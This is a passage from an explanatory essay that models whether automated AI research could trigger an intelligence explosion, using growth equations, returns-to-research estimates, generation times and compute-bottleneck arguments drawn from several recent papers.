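The language model inside the agent never changed, and neither did the procedure that chose which versions to build on. Eighty rounds are too few to show where the gains would have stopped. Ord thinks an agent that repeatedly redesigns the software around a fixed model might make some improvements, but would probably run out of them quickly unless the model improved as well.

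Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released AutoResearch, the simplest of the three loops, in 2026. An AI agent edits a short program that trains a small language model. It trains the model for five minutes on a single chip, uses a test it can't change to measure how well the model predicts unseen text, and keeps the edit only if the result has improved. Karpathy reported that the agent tried roughly 700 changes in about two days and found about 20 that helped. The same changes also worked on a larger model. Although he had already tuned the program by hand, together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

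About 97% of the agent's attempts produced no improvement, which hardly matters when each attempt takes five minutes but would matter a great deal if each took a month on thousands of chips. The agent was also improving a different model from the one it ran on, so its gains did not make it a better researcher. For the process to become self-improving, someone would have to apply such gains to training the agent's own successor.

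According to Cunningham and colleagues, people often observe informally that returns to this sort of automated optimisation diminish quickly. Cunningham and his colleague Manish Shetty have modelled this pattern by comparing AI research to apple picking.

### When only part of the work gets faster

AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a "growth spurt", a burst of progress that then stalls. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which takes 50 hours of computation, and that AI can improve only the second. If AI repeatedly halves the time the second process takes, the total falls from 100 hours to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. Even if the second process becomes a thousand times more efficient, the first still takes 50 hours, so training as a whole can't double in efficiency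 until the first improves too.

A process can also have its own limit. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, the best possible version is only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic architecture of models, where checking takes many. The three loops above fit this expectation, since each had a quick automatic score.

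AI that gets better at AI research may not get better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into algorithmic progress, so algorithms could in principle improve faster and faster while AI's ability to manage a hospital or negotiate a treaty hardly changed. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if gains in algorithmic efficiency kept carrying over to them, which might stop if, for example, training data for broad skills ran short.

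In the near term, Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones, though they admit that the clean division is a simplification. Easily checked work includes much of mathematics and programming, and the optimisation of algorithms, so even a narrow acceleration would have large effects outside AI laboratories.

Ord considers the extreme case of a system with unlimited effective compute. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A program can check a proof or a piece of code, but it can't check in the same way whether a business strategy was wise or a novel is good. Ord suggests that performance may level off where no such check exists, however much computation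 the system has. An explosion in efficiency could therefore run its full course and still leave a system worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

He makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, a popular measure of progress. It measures how long a task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, based on the time a skilled person would need. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, or be unable to keep learning after training. A rapid rise on a measure like this could look like the second step when the first was still incomplete.

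### Would automated researchers find the missing methods?

One reply is that these gaps are themselves problems in AI research. If human researchers would eventually discover how to make AI learn from few examples, or how to train it on tasks where no program can check the answer, then a system that does all of AI research at least as well as they do would discover it too, and sooner if it works faster. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might find a method that learns from very little data and keeps learning in use. Progress in a narrow area could then quickly spread to many others.

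Progress on some of these problems is also easier to check than the skills that solving them would unlock. A program can measure how many examples a new training method needs before a model masters an unfamiliar game, while no program can reliably grade a business strategy. An automated laboratory could use that measurement as a score to guide its search for better ways of learning, much as AutoResearch did with its own score. However, it might find methods that do well only on the chosen games.

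The reply seems sound to me for full automation, since a system that can do everything AI researchers do can also do whatever they would have done to reach AGI. The reply fails if the system lacks an ability that the research itself requires. A person who spends six months on a problem learns from each failed attempt and comes to see the problem differently. An AI that can't learn after training has to rely on notes, which may not be enough for the hardest problems. If only a researcher who already learns continually can find a method of continual learning for AI, the automated laboratory will be stuck until people find one.

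### Does AI research need general ability?

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a gradual path in which AI becomes a better programmer, then works more independently, and finally makes discoveries. One scientist at a leading company thought a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at AI research. Fifteen, including some sceptics, distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. These numbers describe only this small group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts and recommendations.

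The interviewees disagreed about what makes AI research hard to automate. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, since he thought much of it was a huge search through the choices that go into building a model. A PhD student thought that current language models could not produce the ideas that change a field. In the student's view, most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Two others thought the hard part was validation, because AI can generate plenty of ideas but also has to tell the good ones from the bad.

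Estimates of this judgement's value vary with the forecaster, but they can be very large. Davidson and Houlden report figures from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. *AI 2027* forecast that a "superhuman coder", with the skills of the best programmers but weaker research taste, would speed up progress about fivefold, and that a "superhuman AI researcher", which would match the best human researchers in everything, would speed it up 417-fold. Both figures are guesses that depend on other guesses. But if the gap between them is even roughly right, automating only the programming would give a laboratory a small part of the speedup from full automation.

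The little direct evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving but doesn't show that it is good enough to automate research. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, an April 2026 model made the better choice 64% of the time, against 50% for the company's 2025 models. They also cite a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which AI-generated research ideas earned high ratings relative to human ones, but rating an idea on paper doesn't show whether it works. Trehan and Chopra had AI systems attempt research on their own and found weaknesses in execution as well as taste.

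Good judgement about experiments is hard to divide into Drexler's separate services. A laboratory with limited chips has to weigh promising ideas about training data against promising ideas about architecture, and whoever decides needs to understand both. But both subjects belong to one field, and many excellent AI researchers have no special talent for law or medicine. This kind of judgement looks more like a deep speciality than like general intelligence, which is a reason to think that a system could have it without being an AGI.

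It may be possible to train a narrow system to do AI research before AGI exists. The system can predict how an experiment will turn out, run it and compare the result with the prediction, which provides an automatic check. Small experiments can provide thousands of these checks, but ideas that transform a field provide very few, and researchers may need years to recognise one. Automated research could therefore become very good at steady improvement long before it could be trusted to find a new paradigm. How much closer this would bring AI to AGI depends on what is still missing. If AGI requires a long series of small changes, like those behind most past gains in algorithmic efficiency, a narrow automated laboratory might find them all. If it requires one or two ideas unlike any that people have had so far, people may have to supply them first.

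## When does self-improvement keep itself going?

An automated laboratory could keep finding improvements more and more slowly, because the easy ideas run out first. But the same improvements make its artificial researchers cheaper to run, so the laboratory can use more of them on the harder ideas. Whether progress slows, stays steady or accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. We can compare the two effects exactly with a few short equations.

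### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In symbols, Bostrom's account of a takeoff is:

dI/dt = O / R

Here dI/dt is the rate at which the system's intelligence, I, rises. O is the optimisation power applied to the system, and R is its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6* treats the formula as true by definition, so whether self-improvement keeps itself going depends on how O and R change as the system improves.

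*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) compares two assumptions about R. Suppose the system does the work of improving itself, so that O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, I grows by the same percentage every year, and a system that doubles in its first year is 1,024 times as intelligent after ten. If R also grows in proportion to I, the two increases cancel and I rises by the same amount every year, so a system that goes from 1 to 2 in its first year reaches only 11 after ten. If R instead halved whenever I doubled, the doublings would take a year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into two years.

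Bostrom expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system further, to hold steady or fall when AI reaches human level. This is because one last insight might make everything else work, the system could quickly read what people have written, and its owners could buy more hardware. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* replies that a project would probably have used up most of these gains on the way to human level. Language models roughly fit this pattern, since they were trained on much of the internet long before they could do research.

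Benthall gives a reason to expect recalcitrance to rise. Intelligence depends heavily on prediction, and an ideal predictor follows Bayes's rule, which combines prior expectations with new data. A system can compute the rule more accurately until its answers are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better prior expectations without data, and it can't collect data without interacting with the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't bring about an explosion by modifying itself alone.

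These limits exist, but the argument doesn't show how close to them the first AGI would be. AI companies also constantly buy hardware and collect data, so the argument is much weaker for a laboratory that builds successors than for a single program with fixed hardware and data.

Benthall also notes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance. Without units, nobody can check whether recalcitrance is rising. Recent models mostly avoid this problem by tracking algorithmic efficiency.

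### The growth equation

These models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. In Ord's notation it is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For Jones, A was the stock of technology. In the AI version it is algorithmic efficiency, and the other symbols mean the following:

- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
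- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. It is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as fast.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is above 0.

The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate:

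(dA/dt) / A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the staff stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.41 years, the third takes 2, and the first ten take about 75 years in total. To keep doubling efficiency every year with λ at 0.6, the laboratory would have to increase its staff by 78% each year. After ten doublings, it would have more than 320 times as many people.

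Jones thought the world economy had escaped this slowdown because better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and a larger population supplied more researchers. Artificial researchers could do the same much faster, since better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If C is the computing power devoted to research and AI does all the work, then:

L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

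dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If computing power is fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. When λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. When they are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. When λ is smaller, growth slows down.

Many researchers express this threshold with the returns parameter r = λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2. Keeping up the pace through one doubling of efficiency then takes 78% more labour, but the doubling supplies 100% more, so the next doubling comes sooner. With β at 0.9, keeping up the pace takes 183% more labour, which is more than the doubling supplies, so progress slows.

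Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities equal 1 at the threshold but differ everywhere else, so a value of r from one paper can't be used directly in another paper's formula.

### Three worked cases

In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares three laboratories with fixed computing power, each of which needs one year for its first doubling.

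| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = λ/β | 1.2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ord's exponent, 1+λ−β | 1.1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | The same | 23% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 0.54 years | 1 year | 6.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| Time for twenty doublings | 11 years | 20 years | 273 years |

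In the first case, the doublings take 1 year, 0.93 years, 0.87 years and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only 14.9 years in total, at which point efficiency becomes infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Researchers who use such models usually expect the models to stop being accurate before then.

Crossing the threshold does not by itself make progress fast. The accelerating laboratory reaches ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, only two and a half years before the laboratory that keeps a constant pace. The differences become much larger later, if there is still room for improvement.

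How strongly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, not on r alone. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, r is again 1.2, but ten doublings take 8.6 years instead of 7.5. If β instead exceeded λ by 0.05, ten doublings would take 11.7 years. So a small error in measuring λ or β could lead us to misjudge which side of the threshold a laboratory is on, while hardly changing the forecast for the first thousandfold gain.

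The starting speed can matter more than the threshold. If the slowing laboratory in the third case needed only a month for its first doubling, it would complete ten doublings in two and a half years, three times as fast as the accelerating laboratory that started with a one-year doubling. Full automation could greatly raise the starting speed. Davidson and Houlden's automated laboratory has 900 times its former research labour, which at λ = 0.6 would make progress about 59 times as fast if nothing else limited it. Progress could therefore be very rapid for a while even if r were below 1.

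### Adding up the loops

Jones's equation uses fixed exponents, and the substitution L = CA assumes that efficiency gains translate fully into research labour. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general method based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities of all the links in a feedback loop to find its strength.

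*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how weak a real loop can be. Google's employees use its search engine while working to improve it. Suppose they spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, and Google makes finding things online 10% faster. This saves 0.05% of their time, so the elasticity of Google's work to its search engine is 0.005. If the saved time speeds up work on the search engine in the same proportion, the whole loop has a strength of 0.005, which is negligible.

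Cunningham and colleagues identify two loops in AI research. In the first, existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In Jones's equation, this loop has a strength of 1−β. In the second, which they call the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. When AI supplies all the labour, a 1% rise in efficiency adds 1% to labour, which adds λ% to the rate of discovery. The core loop therefore has a strength of λ.

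Progress accelerates if the strengths add up to more than 1. Here the sum is 1−β+λ, which is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. For more general cases, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

In Jones's model the first term is λ/β, or r, and the assumption L = CA sets the product of the other two terms to 1. If research effort grows proportionally less than efficiency, an r slightly above 1 may not be enough. For example, if a 1% gain in efficiency added only 0.8% to research effort, an r of 1.2 would give a total of 0.96, and progress would slow down.

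This form also removes part of the problem with units. Squaring every score on a capability test would double the third term and halve the second, leaving the product unchanged. Researchers can therefore estimate the strength of the loop without agreeing on a scale for capability, although they still need a test that reflects the abilities research requires. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the return to research in AI is about 1 and that today's feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

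While people still do some of the work, the core loop is weaker. Suppose human and AI labour are interchangeable. If AI supplies half of the total, a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to total labour. Progress accelerates only if r times AI's share of the labour is above 1. If r is 1.2, AI has to supply more than 83% of the labour. At Bostrom's crossover, where the system contributes just over half of the effort, r would have to be almost 2. So self-sustaining improvement may start much later than the crossover, or never.

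Some loops run outside the laboratory. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the core loop, so the total can exceed 1 even if each loop alone is below 1. They expect the economic loops to be slower. An improved training program can be ready within days, while a new data centre takes much longer to build.

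### Improvement comes in rounds

In all these equations, improvement is continuous. But AI companies improve their systems in rounds, and researchers can't use a better model until it finishes training. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

Nuclear reactors show how much generation time matters. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, just enough to sustain the reaction. Its intensity doubled every two minutes because a few of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The multiplication factor determined whether the reaction grew, but the length of each generation made a 1,200-fold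 difference to its speed. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only as a simple case of a process that feeds itself, and does not claim that AI has to behave the same way.

Improving in rounds also changes what kind of growth is possible. Take the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years. In continuous time, A becomes infinite after one year. If the improvement instead arrives once a year, each new value is A + A², so A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds have happened by then and each adds a finite amount.

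To reach infinity in a finite time, then, a process has to fit infinitely many rounds into that time. Ord proves that growth of this kind, which he calls singular, happens if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
2. The improvements add up to more than any limit.

Rounds that take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on meet the first condition, because they add up to two years. Rounds that take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit. The second condition is much easier to meet, because each round can add the same amount as the last, or even a little less. Doing extremely well on one condition doesn't make up for failing the other.

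### Solomonoff's four years

The simplest example of a process that meets both conditions is Ord's version of a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed first doubles in two years, and artificial researchers do all the work of improving the chips they run on. Each doubling makes them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers's ever-faster designers follow the same timetable.

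This is unrealistic because the later rounds would be too short. The researchers would have a day and a half to complete the tenth doubling, including making the new chips, and about two minutes to complete the twentieth.

The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes money. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the percentage rate of progress was proportional to the size of the computer science community, including its artificial members, and that spending on computers added artificial members. He considered three levels of spending. The highest would buy as much research capacity in its first year as the whole human community had, and the model then reached infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.51 years, less than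 five times as long as with the highest.

Solomonoff took the infinities as a sign that his equations would break down. But he thought research capacity would very likely grow a hundredfold within the eleven years of the middle case.

In terms of Jones's equation, he assumed that λ was 1 and β was 0, so that researchers never duplicated work and ideas never became harder to find. These are the most favourable values within Jones's limits. Ord objects that chip progress has required more and more labour and capital. With the exponents from the first worked case, each doubling would take 7% less time than the last, instead of 50% less.

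### How much does the correction change?

Ord's theorem concerns what happens in the limit, and a process can meet his conditions without being fast. In the first of his two extreme examples, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A, but A never reaches infinity. In the second, A does reach infinity, even though the nth round adds only 1/n to it, because the rounds are very slightly shorter, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01.

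Suppose both examples start with A at 1 and a first round that lasts one year. In the first, A grows to a number with 620 digits in just over two years. In the second, A rises by only about 14 in the first 13 years and takes a century to reach infinity. The first process would be far more alarming to anyone who has to prepare for superintelligence, even though it has no singularity.

The correction may also matter little in the early stages. In the first worked case, the continuous curve is a good approximation as long as each doubling takes many rounds. If a round took a month, the approximation would hold until a doubling also took about a month, which happens after 36 doublings, when algorithms are about 70 billion times as efficient as at the start. If a round took a year, the approximation would be poor from the beginning.

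Ord does establish that growth can accelerate without becoming infinite at any date. If an AI's ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, a forecaster who used only the standard equation would conclude that it was heading for infinity, but the same figures also fit a curve that stays finite at every date. Measurements over a limited period cannot distinguish the two curves without an assumption about what happens later. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

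He doesn't find this reassuring about safety. If automated research made everything ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### From human speed to machine speed

A minimum generation time would end the acceleration in Solomonoff's example. Suppose no round can take less than 3 months. The first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, but every later one also takes 3 months. Growth accelerates for less than four years and then stays at four doublings a year, which multiplies computing speed by 16 annually.

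Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly follow a similar path. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, progress levels off as the system approaches some ceiling. This path requires each round to multiply ability by about the same factor. If each round only added the same amount, growth in the third stage would be linear.

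The minimum time for a round of self-improvement depends on which part of AI development it improves. Ord estimates that a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. Designing a better way to train a large model takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. The shortest rounds are the easiest to automate, but each covers only a small part of what makes AI better.

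Superintelligence could fall anywhere on this path. If it required a thousandfold gain in efficiency and the ceiling were a hundredfold above AGI, recursive self-improvement would work very well for a while but stop before reaching superintelligence. If the ceiling were a millionfold above AGI, a laboratory could pass superintelligence while growth was still accelerating.

### Efficiency is easier to model than intelligence

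Ord warns that models built on L = CA leave out improvements that make each artificial researcher cleverer. Cunningham and colleagues include these by letting AI labour depend on both the number of researchers and their capability. Their model must then specify how number trades off against capability, for example how many average researchers would match one brilliant one. They consider the effect of capability on research effort the hardest part of their model to measure.

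The difference could make progress faster. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that making a machine n times as powerful would increase its scientific output by much more than a factor of n, because its parts would communicate far better than human scientists do. If he was right, combining computing power in one mind would avoid much of the duplication that keeps λ below 1. He had no measurements to support this, and today's language models often work as many separate copies that exchange text.

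Measuring intelligence directly would raise the same problem of scale as chess ratings, because whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on the choice of test. Ord shows that whether there is a singularity depends less on this choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too. But this result doesn't hold for a measure with a maximum, such as a success rate.

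So even if we knew λ, β and the generation time exactly, we could calculate only how long a given number of efficiency doublings would take. We would still have to estimate how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence.

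## What could slow the improvement down?

An automated laboratory can keep speeding up only if r is high enough and the laboratory doesn't run short of anything it needs. Estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. The laboratory might also run short of computing power for experiments, training data, reliable ways to judge superhuman work, or new chips.

### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

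The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both have grown by 10% a year for a long time, r is about 1. If efficiency has grown by only 5% a year while research effort has grown by 10%, r is about 0.5. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this method with more elaborate ones and applies them to the whole US economy. It measures efficiency by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which makes r about 0.27. A statistical model that allows for random ups and downs gave a similar result, 0.25.

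If r were 0.25 in AI research, self-improvement would slow down quickly. After efficiency doubled, keeping up the pace would take 16 times as much labour, but the doubling would supply only twice as much.

Erdil and colleagues warn that the evidence for this figure is weak. Research effort and productivity rose so steadily together that the data barely distinguish λ from β. For that purpose, 67 years of figures contain about as much information as three independent observations. The researchers couldn't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean the effort they counted had no effect on productivity.

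Deciding whose effort to count is also hard. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, became much more efficient in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Counting only the people who worked on chess programs would miss the research elsewhere that made neural networks useful, but counting every AI researcher would include much work unrelated to chess. The choice affects the estimate of r because the number of people in a small new field can grow much faster than in a large one, and faster growth in effort for the same gain in efficiency means a lower r.

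For AI itself, the research organisation Epoch AI has estimated r from computer vision, where programs learn to recognise images. Each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on Epoch's work in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier Forethought paper, to argue that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 and adjust it for the ways an automated laboratory would differ from past research. Their r measures the return to thinking alone, with the computing power for experiments held fixed.

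| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes each artificial researcher more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning, help too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing, so no new scale offers fresh, easy ideas | 1.7 |
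| Returns get worse by 2030 as algorithms approach their limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments affect the answer more than the data do. The first assumes that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of artificial researchers twice. Davidson and Houlden chose 2 as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With 1.7 the final r would be about 1.0, at the threshold, and with 2.5 about 1.5. They give a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate at first.

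Genewein and colleagues think that new ideas becoming harder to find may slow progress only slightly. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people took decades. But an operator could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, or wait a little over a year for effective compute to grow enough to run them at the original cost.

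The comparison shows how quickly a laboratory could respond to a shortage of researchers, but the laboratory can move its chips only once. After that, extra labour has to come from better algorithms or new hardware, and if r is below 1, better algorithms won't supply enough. Genewein and colleagues also limit their argument to the thinking part of research, since extra researchers still have to run experiments.

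### How fast are algorithms improving?

Estimates of r for language models depend on how fast their algorithms have been improving, and published figures differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list several, including a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level in pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from text, fell by a factor of three a year. For the whole process of building a model, one later estimate is a factor of 3.5 a year and another, from Ho in 2026, is a factor of ten. Genewein and colleagues add a figure of about six from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and others published in December 2025. *A Rosetta Stone* used a statistical method to put many tests on one scale, so that it could track progress after models had mastered the older tests.

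Other figures are lower. The computation needed to match GPT-2's pre-training performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how the gain depends on model size. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its results imply 2.5-fold progress a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

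Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The table shows the value of r that each efficiency estimate would imply under this assumption.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
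| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

These values of r aren't strictly comparable, because the higher estimates cover more than pre-training and come from different years. Research effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grows more than threefold a year, the same improvement in algorithms implies a lower r.

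This r also measures the return to all research inputs together, including chips for experiments. If thinking accounts for half of research effort, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the number of chips stays fixed, the return to thinking alone is half as large. An r of 1.6 then becomes 0.8. It would rise back above 1 only if better algorithms made the artificial researchers more capable as well as more numerous.

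### Gains that need bigger models

Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type. They trained both at many sizes and measured how much computation each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Much of the transformer's advantage therefore appears only in large models. Other improvements, such as a better rule for adjusting the network's parameters during training, seemed to help about equally at every size.

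An automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips could stop making progress if its new algorithms need more computation than it has. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A measures the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. Suppose T is 100. If A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to a million, capability stays at 10,000 because T is still 100.

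They also reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they knew their computers were about to get larger. A laboratory with fixed hardware would have reason to look for methods that work at its own scale, as university researchers already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

Davidson and Houlden allow for this problem when they lower r from 3 to 1.7. They compare two estimates of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 16 months when researchers measured it at a fixed level of performance, and every 9 months in Epoch's broader estimate, so the first rate is 56% of the second. The difference between small and large language models suggests a slightly bigger correction, because growth of 1.5-fold a year is only 44% as fast as growth of 2.5-fold on a logarithmic scale. Using 44% instead of 56% would reduce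 their final r from 1.2 to about 0.9, which is below the threshold, although the two comparisons don't measure exactly the same thing.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a promising idea works. If millions of artificial researchers share the chips that a few thousand people used before, most may spend their time waiting to use them. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

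Economists call two inputs complements if a shortage of one limits how much more of the other can help. Bakers and ovens are complements, since a bakery with one oven gains little by hiring a hundred bakers. Inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. A common formula covers both cases:

Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If K and L are both 1, Y is also 1.

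If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the effect on output depends on ρ. When ρ is −1, L^ρ is 1/L, which shrinks towards zero. Y then approaches (0.5)^(−1) = 2, so even unlimited labour can only double output. When ρ is −0.2, the cap is (0.5)^(−5) = 32. Output has no cap when ρ is 0, where the formula becomes Y = √(KL), or when ρ is positive.

| | 10 times the labour | 900 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
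|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| ρ = −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| ρ = 0 | 3.2 | 30 | 1,000 | No cap |
| ρ = 0.5 | 4.3 | 240 | 250,500 | No cap |

The 900-fold column matches Davidson and Houlden's fully automated laboratory. Its extra labour would barely double research output if ρ were −1 but would multiply it by 240 if ρ were 0.5. The two middle rows differ only threefold in that column, although only one has a cap. A laboratory could therefore speed up greatly before reaching a cap, provided ρ was only slightly negative.

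In the long run, any cap prevents unlimited acceleration. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) prove that with fixed chips and a negative ρ, growth can become explosive only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

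### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily computing power and labour can replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

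This method gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee. If this estimate is right, a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

But AI researchers also need larger experiments as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. This time σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and large experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

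The data can't settle which version is right. They cover only 27 combinations of company and year, and the staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu didn't have yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used to train released models, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year was used for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, σ wouldn't change, but it could if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could badly distort the second estimate, because their assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant.

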